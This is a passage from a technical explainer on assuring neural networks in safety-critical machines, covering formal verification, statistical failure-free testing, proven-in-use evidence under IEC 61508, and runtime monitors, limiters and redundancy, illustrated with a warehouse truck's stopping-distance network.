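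Simple intervals often fail here. For example, a controller might halve an error x at every step by adding −0.5x to it. If x starts between 0 and 1, it is between 0 and 0.5 after one step and between 0 and 0.25 after two. Interval arithmetic treats x and the correction as independent, so it adds the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.5 to 0 and gets −0.5 to 1. After the second step, the range is −1 to 1.25. The calculated range grows by half at each step while the true range shrinks by half, so a stable controller seems unstable. Tools such as CORA and NNV use more elaborate shapes that keep track of how the quantities are related.

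Developers can try to prove that the system never leaves a safe set of states, instead of following it step by step. They look for a set that contains no unsafe state and that the system cannot leave in a single step, which means it can never leave. Verifying an unlimited period of operation then requires only one check, which an ordinary tool can perform if the controller and the model of the machine are combined into one network.

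The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this type, on networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and systems with two to six state variables. Each problem covered the entire range of states. Three tools solved all 12, finding six of the proposed safe sets valid and six invalid. In a related set of 80 problems about whether a controller keeps a quadrotor stable, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80, while the next best tool solved nine. Small control systems can therefore be checked, but not yet with every tool.

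All these results depend on the model of the machine. In the quadrotor problems, the model is a small network trained to approximate the equations of flight, so the proof applies to that approximation. Tsujio and colleagues also use a network as the model, with ordinary code as the controller, but they add the model's largest possible error at every step. For the truck, the corresponding error would come from the braking force and the delay before the brakes act, which engineers have to measure. If worn brakes exert less force than the model assumes, the truck can leave the safe set even though the proof is correct.

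## Testing: how many failure-free trials a claim needs

If the truck's developers have checked their network against the reference distance D for every input, random tests provide no further evidence about its arithmetic. The developers still have to test the complete truck, because D depends on assumptions about its brakes and the floor. A pedestrian detector has no reference function, so tests on sampled scenes may be the main evidence for it.

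*Statistical testing* means drawing trials at random from the conditions of real use and counting the failures. It can establish an upper limit on how often failures occur, which is the kind of limit the SIL targets set, but it can't show that a failure is impossible.

### The failure-free rule

The arithmetic is the same as for random samples from a box of inputs, except that the trials now have to follow real use. A network that fails on a share p of demands gets through n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.01, this falls just below 5 per cent at n = 299. A network that fails on 1 per cent of demands or more would therefore pass a test of 299 trials less than one time in twenty. After such a test, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.01. In general, the claim needs

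n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

trials without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Claimed limit on failures per demand | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 29 | 44 |
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When a target is given as failures per hour, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. This chance falls to 5 per cent when λt is about 3, so a claim that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour needs about 300,000 failure-free hours. A claim of 10⁻⁶ needs 3 million hours, or about 340 years.

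Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figures in round numbers. The 95 per cent confidence is the chance that a network exactly at the permitted failure rate would fail at least once during the test. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the requirement, but that chance also depends on how likely that was before testing.

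A network needs a failure rate far below the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on 0.5 per cent of demands meets a limit of 1 per cent, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. For a 95 per cent chance, it can fail on no more than about one demand in 5,800.

### What one failure costs

A single failure doesn't rule out the claim, but the test has to be longer. The probability of at most one failure must now be no more than 5 per cent:

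(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Failures allowed | Trials for 10⁻² | Trials for 10⁻³ | Hours for 10⁻⁶ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 6.3 million |

The testers have to choose the row before they start. If they plan 299 trials and extend the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, a network that fails on 1 per cent of demands has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing overall. The assessor may also reject a network with a known dangerous fault, however low its failure rate.

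### What counts as a trial

In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) defines a trial by a known starting state, an input that triggers the function, and an outcome that is either success or failure. The rule holds only if each trial's outcome is independent of earlier ones and the probability of failure stays the same.

Stored state can break both conditions, and Ladkin and Littlewood accept that little safety-related software, if any, is strictly stateless. A frozen feedforward network is stateless, so it suits this kind of test better than most programs. If the surrounding software averages past speed readings, each trial has to be the whole sequence of readings, starting from a reset.

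Each kind of situation must also occur as often in the test as in real use. Suppose a version of the truck's network underestimates the distance on one in five stops with a full load on a steep slope, and never otherwise. In a warehouse where 1 stop in 1,000 is like this, the network fails on 0.02 per cent of stops and has a 94 per cent chance of passing a 299-trial test there. In a warehouse where 1 stop in 10 is like this, it fails on 2 per cent of stops, twice the 1 per cent limit that the test seemed to establish.

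Some of the conditions that matter may be ones nobody suspects. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. An image network could similarly depend on something its developers never meant it to use, such as the colour of the floor behind the people in its training images.

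Independence is a particular problem with video. A camera at 30 frames a second produces 300 frames in ten seconds, all of much the same scene. If the network misses a person in one frame, it will probably miss the same person in the next. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames in each clip and r is the correlation between failures within a clip. With ten clips of 300 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the 3,000 frames count as about 11 independent trials.

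A test without failures can't be used to estimate that correlation, so it is safer to count each encounter with a person as one trial. Encounters filmed in one warehouse on one day may still be correlated, because they share the same lighting, camera and staff.

### Wrong labels and worn-out test sets

Every trial needs a correct verdict. For images, this usually comes from labels that people have added, and labelling mistakes can make the network look worse or better than it is. If 1 per cent of labels make a correct answer look wrong, even a perfect network has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 trials with no recorded failure. If the labellers overlook the same half-hidden people as the network, those failures are not counted. When only 80 per cent of failures can be detected from the labels, a claim of 10⁻² needs 373 trials instead of 299.

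Developers tend to re-examine the trials that the network seems to have failed. This removes false alarms but doesn't find failures that were recorded as passes, so it can only improve the score. Developers should also re-examine a random sample of the apparent passes.

Reusing a test set weakens the evidence too. Suppose a team tries 20 networks on the same 299 trials, and each fails on a different 1 per cent of demands. The chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. If the team names all 20 candidates beforehand, it can correct for this by replacing 0.05 in the rule with 0.05/20, which raises the number of trials only to 597. No such correction works if the team retrains the network on the failures, because the network can learn those cases. An independent tester should therefore keep the final test set sealed and use it once.

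Retraining also resets the count, as any change to a program's design does. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that fails ten times in 10,000 hours, after which its developers fix all ten faults. The corrected program has no known faults, but there is much less evidence of its reliability than there would be for a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing. The problem is worse for a network, because retraining can change its outputs for inputs unrelated to the original failure. A manufacturer that retrained its trucks' network every month would need about 410 trucks running day and night to collect 300,000 hours on each version.

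### Can software have a failure probability at all?

Daniels and Tudor argue that it usually can't. They accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but not that the probability of success is the same every time. One of their examples is a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and then wraps round to zero, which makes the program fail. Another is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020.

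Ladkin replies that neither example describes a valid series of trials. The counter carries information from one run to the next, so the runs are not independent. In the other example, the date is an input, and the test never included 29 February.

The leap-year example is also less damaging than it looks. By the failure-free rule, 35,040 hours support only a claim of less than one failure in about 11,700 hours, and a program that fails once every four years meets that claim. But a failure rate doesn't show that every copy would fail on the same day, which could be far worse than the same number of failures spread over four years.

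According to Daniels and Tudor, the aviation software standard DO-178C warns that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate, while the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, defend the statistical approach using the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its software-based primary protection system was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that it met this target. The target was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system.

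Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and developers who only follow the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

There is a strong case for assigning a failure probability to a small frozen network. Even Daniels and Tudor allow that the probability might be constant for an interlock written in pure logic with no stored state, and a logic-gate network fits that description. Their objections about a changing environment still apply, especially to perception.

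They are also right that no number of failure-free trials can show that the requirements themselves are safe. They attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents to unsafe requirements that the software carried out correctly. If the truck's developers judged each trial against D and the formula for D was wrong, the truck would pass every test and still stop too late.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

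The required test time is inversely proportional to the failure rate claimed, so the strictest targets would take too long to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

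Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its developers removed one bug and on 0.08 per cent after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

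Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by *Bayesian* reasoning, which starts from a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. An observer who knows nothing about a program beforehand, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 good hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even, and the chance of a million more is about one in a thousand. To expect a billion hours with even odds, the observer would first have to see a billion.

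People have read too much into these results, which concern extreme targets. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) points out that Littlewood and Strigini are often credited with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, which they never proposed. How much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

### Getting more from each trial

Simulation is the most obvious way to run more trials. If the truck makes 20 safety stops an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour allows one failure in 20 million stops, and demonstrating that rate takes 60 million failure-free stops. At one real stop a minute, this would take 114 years. A simulator that ran 1,000 stops a second would finish in 17 hours.

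Functions that rarely have to act need the least testing time. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a month needs only 16 days. They add that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. A small network with a reference function largely avoids that difficulty.

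Littlewood and Strigini agree in their 2011 article that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test equipment is accurate and the verdicts are correct. If the simulated brakes are 10 per cent stronger than the real ones, all 60 million simulated stops contain the same error, and running another 60 million won't reveal it. The developers therefore need real brake tests to check the simulator, though far fewer than 60 million.

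*Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then weighting the results by how common those conditions are. Suppose the developers have proved that the truck can fail only on steep slopes with a full load, which account for 1 stop in 1,000. To show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 stops overall, they only need to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 100 of these. That takes 299 trials instead of almost 300,000. But the result depends on an accurate weight. If such stops are really 1 in 100, the true limit is ten times higher. The method is also little help with a pedestrian detector whose developers can't say where it is likely to fail.

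Other evidence can strengthen the claim. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect such arguments to keep relying on expert judgement, because much of the uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge. A conservative calculation assumes the worst wherever the expert has given no opinion. If an expert is 99 per cent sure that a network fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, the calculation assumes a 1 per cent chance that it fails on every demand. The overall probability of failure is then about 0.011, of which 0.01 comes from the expert's 1 per cent doubt.

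Testing is good at removing this kind of doubt, since a network that always fails doesn't survive a single trial. Let q be the probability, before any testing, that the network never fails in its operating domain. If it can fail, the worst case after n successful trials is a p that is high enough to matter but low enough to have escaped notice. The quantity p(1 − p)ⁿ is largest when p is about 1/n, and the probability of failure on the next demand is then at most about

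0.37 × (1 − q)/(q × n).

With 2,995 successful trials, this is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for q = 0.9 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for q = 0.5. These figures average over the remaining uncertainty, so they are not directly comparable with a 95 per cent limit, but they show how much a credible proof can add to a modest test.

The main difficulty is justifying q. A good record of past projects is not enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so even ten successes leave a 1-in-12 chance of failure. Proof is a better basis, but in 2011 they complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) treat the reliability of such judgements as needing evaluation too.

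In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problems. The truck's estimator, with every input checked against a formula, is close to such a problem, so a high q is defensible for the network itself. For a pedestrian detector, q is practically zero because everyone expects it to miss a pedestrian eventually, so this argument gives no useful limit.

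### Proven in use

A manufacturer may prefer to count the hours its product has already run. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives guidance, rather than requirements, on using this operating record as evidence for existing software. The text discussed in Ladkin (2015), *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, recommends using such evidence particularly for operating systems, library modules and compilers.

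Daniels and Tudor reproduce the 2010 edition's table of the failure-free experience needed for each SIL. At 95 per cent confidence, SIL 1 needs 3 million hours, SIL 2 needs 30 million and SIL 3 needs 300 million. These figures correspond to the strict end of each SIL's band, so they are ten times what the failure-free rule gives for the upper limit. Their copy gives 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99 per cent confidence, which must be a misprint for 4.6 million, since higher confidence can't require fewer hours.

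Ladkin and Littlewood warn against simply looking up a number in the table. They describe a typical client who has 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3. One trial of an operating system is everything that happens between start-up and shutdown, and the same sequence of inputs almost never occurs twice, so the client can't show that future use will resemble the past. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls having to evaluate a similar claim from a company, which argued that its software suited new American reactors because it had run for decades without failing.

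A frozen network avoids the operating system's problem because each input and its output form a complete trial, but its failures in service are easy to miss. If the truck's estimate of its stopping distance is 0.3 m too short but there are 5 m of clear floor ahead, nothing happens and nobody reports it. A record with no accidents may therefore still include failures. To count failure-free hours, the truck would have to log every estimate and compare it with the distance it took to stop.

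With such logs, a large fleet could collect evidence quickly. If 10,000 trucks each run for 4,000 hours a year, they reach the annex's 30 million hours for SIL 2 in nine months. Daniels and Tudor object that running many copies briefly is not equivalent to running one copy for a long time. For a network without memory, this matters only to the extent that conditions change over time, but nine months of records might leave out the coldest part of winter or the wear on older brakes.

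The next edition revises these rules, and IEC's summary of Part 7 lists new wording, explanations and examples for Annex D. Part 3 will include a 2016 technical specification, which Ladkin and Littlewood describe as a project to define when software is proven in use. According to IEC, the new edition extends the specification's requirements to systematic capability 3 and 4, the grades for SIL 3 and SIL 4 functions. If the annex's figures stay the same, a SIL 3 claim for the truck's network would need seven and a half years of failure-free records from the whole fleet, with no retraining in that time.

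## Monitoring and limiting the network in operation

Besides running tests and proofs before a network enters service, developers can design the system around it so that a wrong output does no harm. Clause 10.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, describes three arrangements: a monitor that switches to a fallback when it detects signs of a problem, a limiter that keeps the output within a safe range, and redundant networks whose outputs go to a vote. Any one of them can be sufficient, and developers can combine them. Under the clause, an architecture that tolerates failures is preferable to one that relies only on improving the AI.

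### Switching to a fallback

Each time the network runs, the monitor checks the network's inputs, output or internal signals. If it finds nothing wrong, the output goes to the machine. Otherwise the program discards the output and uses the fallback, which contains no AI. The fallback may be a simpler controller, or it may just cut the power.

Input checks matter because developers usually can't verify how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Limits on each input catch only some of these cases. Suppose the truck's training data contain stops from high speed with no load and stops from low speed with a full load. A fully loaded truck at 4 m/s is within the limits for both speed and load, but the data contain nothing like it. Such gaps become more common as the number of inputs grows.

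An output check compares the network's output with a known limit or with a second model of the same quantity, so it can catch a wrong output whatever the cause. The monitor also has to switch to the fallback early enough. If it rejects an output when a truck has 3 m of clear floor and needs 4 m to stop, the fallback cannot prevent a collision.

### Clipping the output

In the second arrangement, conventional code calculates an acceptable range for the current inputs and replaces any output outside it with the nearest acceptable value. For the truck, the code could calculate how far a fully loaded truck would travel on the steepest permitted slope and never use a shorter distance.

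This is safe, but it makes the network almost pointless. At 2 m/s the worst-case distance is 2.23 m. With half a tonne on a 3 per cent slope, the specification allows an estimate of at most 2.22 m, so the limiter would override every correct estimate. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can reduce a system to imitating its limiter.

Limiters are more useful when several outputs are acceptable. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adds a corrector to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The corrector enforces only written constraints, changing a network's advice if it breaks one. Every input has some permitted advice, so all 45 corrected networks are guaranteed to meet these constraints, including the networks that broke one before correction.

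### Machines with momentum

A fixed limit can fail if the machine takes time to respond. Suppose a large network drives the truck towards a wall, and a limiter sets the commanded speed to zero within 2.3 m of it. From 2 m/s, the truck stops in time even in the worst case. From 4 m/s, it covers 1.4 m before the brakes act, and with a full load on the steepest slope it hits the wall at about 3.7 m/s. The limiter gave the correct command, but too late for any command to prevent the collision.

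A *barrier function* solves this by taking the machine's state into account. For the truck it can be

h = clear distance − worst-case stopping distance at the current speed.

The truck can still stop before the wall from any state in which h is at least zero, and these states form the *recoverable set*. Ten times a second, the limiter calculates what h would be a tenth of a second later if it let the network's command through. If h would still be at least zero, the limiter passes the command to the motor; otherwise, it brakes the truck to a standstill. The truck never hits the wall, whatever the network commands, because every command the limiter passes keeps the truck in the recoverable set.

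At 2 m/s, the truck needs 2.43 m of clear floor to hold its speed for another tenth of a second, and 2.62 m to accelerate at 1 m/s² for that time. With 2.5 m clear, the limiter lets the network hold the speed but not increase it. The guarantee assumes that the wall stands still, the distance sensor works and the brakes deliver their specified force.

TR 5469 notes that such sets are usually conservative, because they allow for the worst case and do not steer the machine back to safer states. It therefore suggests using the barrier function to trigger a conventional controller. Here, braking serves as that controller.

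### Redundant networks and voting

Three networks can each estimate the same quantity, and a simple program can use the middle estimate, so one bad estimate does no harm. If each network errs dangerously on 1 demand in 100 and the errors are independent, at least two err on about 3 × 0.01² = 3 × 10⁻⁴ of demands.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 1 demand in 100 is hard, and that each network errs on half of the hard demands and on about 0.5 per cent of the others. Each network still errs on about 1 demand in 100 overall. But at least two of the three err on half of the hard demands, so the vote fails on about 5 × 10⁻³ of all demands, which is half the failure rate of a single network.

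For a stopping distance, it is better to use the longest of the three estimates, because it is too short only if all three are. In this example, all three are too short on about 1.3 × 10⁻³ of demands. Using the longest estimate also makes the truck brake earlier than it otherwise would.

Redundant hardware channels can also fail together. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) accounts for this by including the probability that a failure affecting one working channel affects them all. Engineers can estimate this probability from experience with similar components, but a newly trained set of networks has no such record. Besides separate teams and training data, TR 5469 suggests separate labelling rules, different sensors, and simulation to show that the networks do not fail together. Different sensors are probably the most valuable of these, because fog can hide a pedestrian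 from all the cameras at once.

### Checks that developers can prove

Three kinds of check need only a few lines of conventional code, which developers can test or prove completely:

| Check | Example for the truck |
|---|---|
| Range | The speed reading must be between 0 and 4 m/s |
| Rate of change | On a level floor, the brakes slow an empty truck by at most 3 m/s², so a reading that drops by more than 0.3 m/s in a tenth of a second suggests a faulty sensor |
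| Physical plausibility | An empty truck on a level floor needs 1.37 m to stop from 2 m/s, so any shorter estimate at that speed is wrong |

They miss believable errors, such as the two-unit network's estimate of 1.4 m where the truck needs 1.72 m.

Rules can also cover a sequence of outputs. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that tracks the objects a driving network has detected. In one case it raised an alarm because a nearby pedestrian vanished from the network's output without leaving the monitored area. The monitor detected 29 of 31 failures that the system itself gave no sign of, and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. The samples are small, and a monitor that missed almost a fifth of failures would still have a 5 per cent chance of detecting at least 29 of 31. Such a rule also works only if the network has detected the pedestrian at least once.

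### Learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs

When developers cannot write a rule that defines a normal input, they can train a detector on examples. The detector learns the usual pattern of the inputs or of the network's internal signals and rejects anything too far from it. This is called *out-of-distribution detection* when the aim is to find inputs unlike the training data. The network sometimes handles unfamiliar inputs correctly and makes errors on familiar ones.

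*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combined three monitors for a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. The first is a conventional rule that compares the aircraft's position and angle with the permitted approach. The second learns the normal ranges of four image properties, including brightness and the amount of edges. The third learns which internal signals accompany correct answers. By a strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 synthetic images.

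*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a network that detects road users with a laser scanner. The monitor summarises the network's internal signals over several scans and estimates whether the network has missed anyone or anything in the corridor ahead. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) tested whether monitors could recognise unfamiliar images while rejecting only about 1 per cent of normal ones.

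| Monitor | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues, all three monitors | 48% of wrong answers | 39% of correct answers |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, most sensitive setting shown | 95% of scans with a missed object | 75.9% of other scans |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, middle setting | 80% | 50.2% |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, least sensitive setting shown | 50% | 23.9% |
| Sateesan and Dushku, range check in hardware | 13.6% of unfamiliar images | About 1% |
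| Sateesan and Dushku, reference detector | 4.9% of unfamiliar images | About 1% |

These results are far too poor for a safety function. The three runway monitors together caught 48 per cent of the errors but rejected 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. The network was still wrong on 18 per cent of the images the monitors accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a supplementary signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

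Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a machine that checks its inputs ten times a second. If the false alarms were independent, the truck would stop about every ten seconds, and its operators would soon ask for a less sensitive setting.

A network's own confidence cannot replace a separate monitor. In the laser-scanner study, a monitor based on confidence did worse than chance. The researchers suggest this is because scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so the network is more likely to be highly confident about at least one of them.

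Learned detectors are better at recognising severe degradation. When Dario and colleagues added strong noise to the runway images, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of them, and the monitor of image properties rejected every one. But with the mildest frosted-glass blur, it caught only a fifth of the errors. Such a detector may therefore be useful when a camera is broken or very dirty, but the safety claim should not depend on it to catch ordinary mistakes.

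### How the failure probabilities combine

If the fallback always works, harm requires a dangerous error by the network and a monitor that misses it:

probability of dangerous failure = probability that the network errs × probability that the monitor misses the error, given that the network has erred.

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on 1 demand in 100 and the monitor misses 5 per cent of those errors. The probability of an undetected dangerous error per demand is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the SIL 3 range for low-demand functions. If the monitor misses half of the errors because the same inputs cause both to fail, the probability is 5 × 10⁻³, which is only in the SIL 2 range.

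The monitor's detection rate therefore has to be measured on cases where this particular network is wrong. Testers might corrupt the network's output at random in ordinary scenes and find that the monitor catches 95 per cent of the errors. But in service the network may err mainly on half-hidden people in poor light, where a monitor that uses the same camera is likely to do badly too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some demands are intrinsically harder than others, so if one channel fails on a demand, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

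Measuring the two probabilities separately saves little testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5 per cent of errors, the testers need 59 errors, and the monitor must catch them all. A network that errs once in 100 demands takes about 5,900 demands to produce that many. Testing the network and monitor together against a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴ takes 5,990 demands.

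The monitor's detection rate can also change when the network improves. In simulated tests of a driving system, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022) found that further training could make the network safer on its own but the whole vehicle less safe. For example, if retraining halved the network's error rate to 1 in 200 but the monitor now missed 20 per cent of the errors instead of 5, the rate of undetected errors would double to 10⁻³. Developers who retrain the network therefore have to test the monitor again, even if it is unchanged.

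The calculation should include false alarms if the fallback carries its own risk. Suppose each unnecessary emergency stop on a busy road has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an injury. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 75.9 per cent would then add a risk of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than the 5 × 10⁻⁴ from missed errors.

### When two probabilities can be multiplied

There is one case in which a simple product is justified. Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex channel and a second channel so simple that it may contain no dangerous design faults at all. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Assume the worst, that a faulty second channel fails on every demand that defeats the first. The system then fails only if the complex channel fails on that demand and the simple channel has a fault. Whether the simple channel has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives, so the probability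 of failure is at most

probability that the complex channel fails × probability that the simple channel is faulty.

If the network errs on 1 demand in 100 and the barrier-function limiter has a 1 per cent chance of containing a dangerous fault, the probability of failure on demand is at most 10⁻⁴. Hardware failures would add to this.

The argument originated with the Sizewell B reactor, where the primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and the hard-wired secondary system is much simpler. It does not extend to learned detectors, because nobody believes that such a detector never misses an error. It also does not help if both channels depend on the same faulty sensor processing. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data.

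The two numbers are also uncertain, and the reasons for doubting them may overlap. For example, an assessor who discovers that the hazard analysis was careless should trust both channels less. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this dependence between the assessor's beliefs, which remains even when multiplying the two numbers is valid.

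### When the network no longer carries the safety function

If the monitor and fallback meet the target even when the network's output is as bad as possible, they alone make up the safety function. The network can then have billions of parameters and be retrained every night. Under TR 5469, the network is at usage level C, or D if it cannot affect the safety function. The full requirements apply to the sensors, the monitor and the brakes, which engineers can develop under existing standards. Poor network outputs may trigger the monitor many times an hour, so the monitor should normally meet the per-hour target.

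This is the best approach when a safe state is easy to reach and ordinary sensors can measure how close the danger is. A machine tool can stop, a heater can switch off, and the truck can brake before a wall. The developers then don't need an argument about what the network has learned.

The worst-case limiter reduces performance. An empty truck on a level floor needs 4.07 m to stop from 4 m/s, but the limiter makes it brake with at least 7.51 m left. The developers could recover much of the difference by using the small network's estimate of the stopping distance instead of the worst case. But an estimate that was too short could then cause a collision, so the network would again be performing the safety function and would have to be simple enough to prove safe.

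Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a robot arm that shares its workspace with a person. The institute worked with the manufacturer Hitachi to add several protective measures around a trained motion planner, following the architecture in TR 5469. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure made the robot safer, and the combination worked better than any single measure. The measures sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without them, but the institute judged the loss of productivity acceptable.

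Monitoring the network is not enough when there is no safe fallback, as in an aircraft, where even a collision-avoidance system's advice to do nothing can be fatal. A simpler controller may still take over, but someone has to show that it is safe in every situation where the monitor might switch to it.

Monitoring also fails when the monitor would need perception. Corsi and colleagues, who route a large model's decisions through a small network with direct sensor readings, give the example that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table. That rule can't be expressed in terms of distance readings. Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. The monitor would then probably be another network, which would be hard to specify and prove safe for the same reasons and would make many of the same errors.

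### Using the monitor only where the proof fails

A failed proof can still be useful, because it often shows in which parts of the operating domain the network is safe. A monitor then has to act only in the other parts. The developers have already listed these, so the monitor can check whether an input falls in one of them and doesn't have to estimate whether the input is unfamiliar.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a *shield*, a monitor that checks each action against written rules and substitutes a safe one if necessary. The method first uses sampling to divide the inputs into boxes that seem safe or unsafe. An exact verifier then checks the seemingly safe boxes and reclassifies any in which it finds a counterexample. The unsafe boxes, about 60,000 on average in one task, are then merged into fewer, larger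 ones so that the program can quickly tell whether an input is in one of them. Merging may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

The researchers tested the method on five networks that move an agent around a simple two-dimensional world. Each network had completed 100 random trials without a collision, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. This is unsurprising, because 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 3 per cent. Running the shield at every step prevented all collisions but made each run 31 to 40 times slower, even though it changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. With the proofs, the shield ran on 29 to 45 per cent of steps, and the slowdown fell to 13 to 22 times. Exact verification took about two hours per network. For a second task, robot navigation, the researchers used sampling instead of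 exact verification, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

In their later work on robots controlled by large models, Corsi and colleagues certified between 79 and 99 per cent of the small network's input domain, again by sampling. The shield changed about 1 per cent of actions or fewer in simulation, but one robot reached its goal in 68 per cent of runs with the shield and 80 per cent without it. A physical robot collided in 28 per cent of runs without the shield and in none of 18 runs with it, though 18 runs are too few to rule out a collision rate of 15 per cent.

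The truck's program could use the same idea with the million cells from the corner argument. It would store one bit per cell (125 kilobytes) recording whether the network's estimate is proved there. In cells without a proof, it would use the worst-case stopping distance for the truck's speed. This would keep most of the network's benefit even if the proof fails in a few places.

If the reference is a table, the table itself can be the fallback. Christensen and colleagues store the right answer for each grid point where a collision-avoidance network is wrong. They also describe a 2021 version that works with continuous regions. Its developers divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove for each box that the network's advice was consistent with the table. When an input falls in a box without a proof, the program uses the stored table entry. This covers the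 inputs between grid points, which a check at grid points alone would miss.

Boniol and colleagues object that the stored entries make the system more complicated and use up part of the memory that the network saves. The entries can take up most of the memory even when the network is rarely wrong. In Christensen and colleagues' system for climbs and descents, the networks give the right advice at 97.8 per cent of grid points, but the entries for the other 2.2 per cent take up 99.4 per cent of the memory.

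## Assembling the safety claim and having it assessed

An assessor who took no part in the work has to agree that the developers' evidence is enough. IEC 61508 requires more independence at higher SILs, ranging from a different person to a different organisation. The assessor normally receives a *safety case*, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it and an argument that connects the two.

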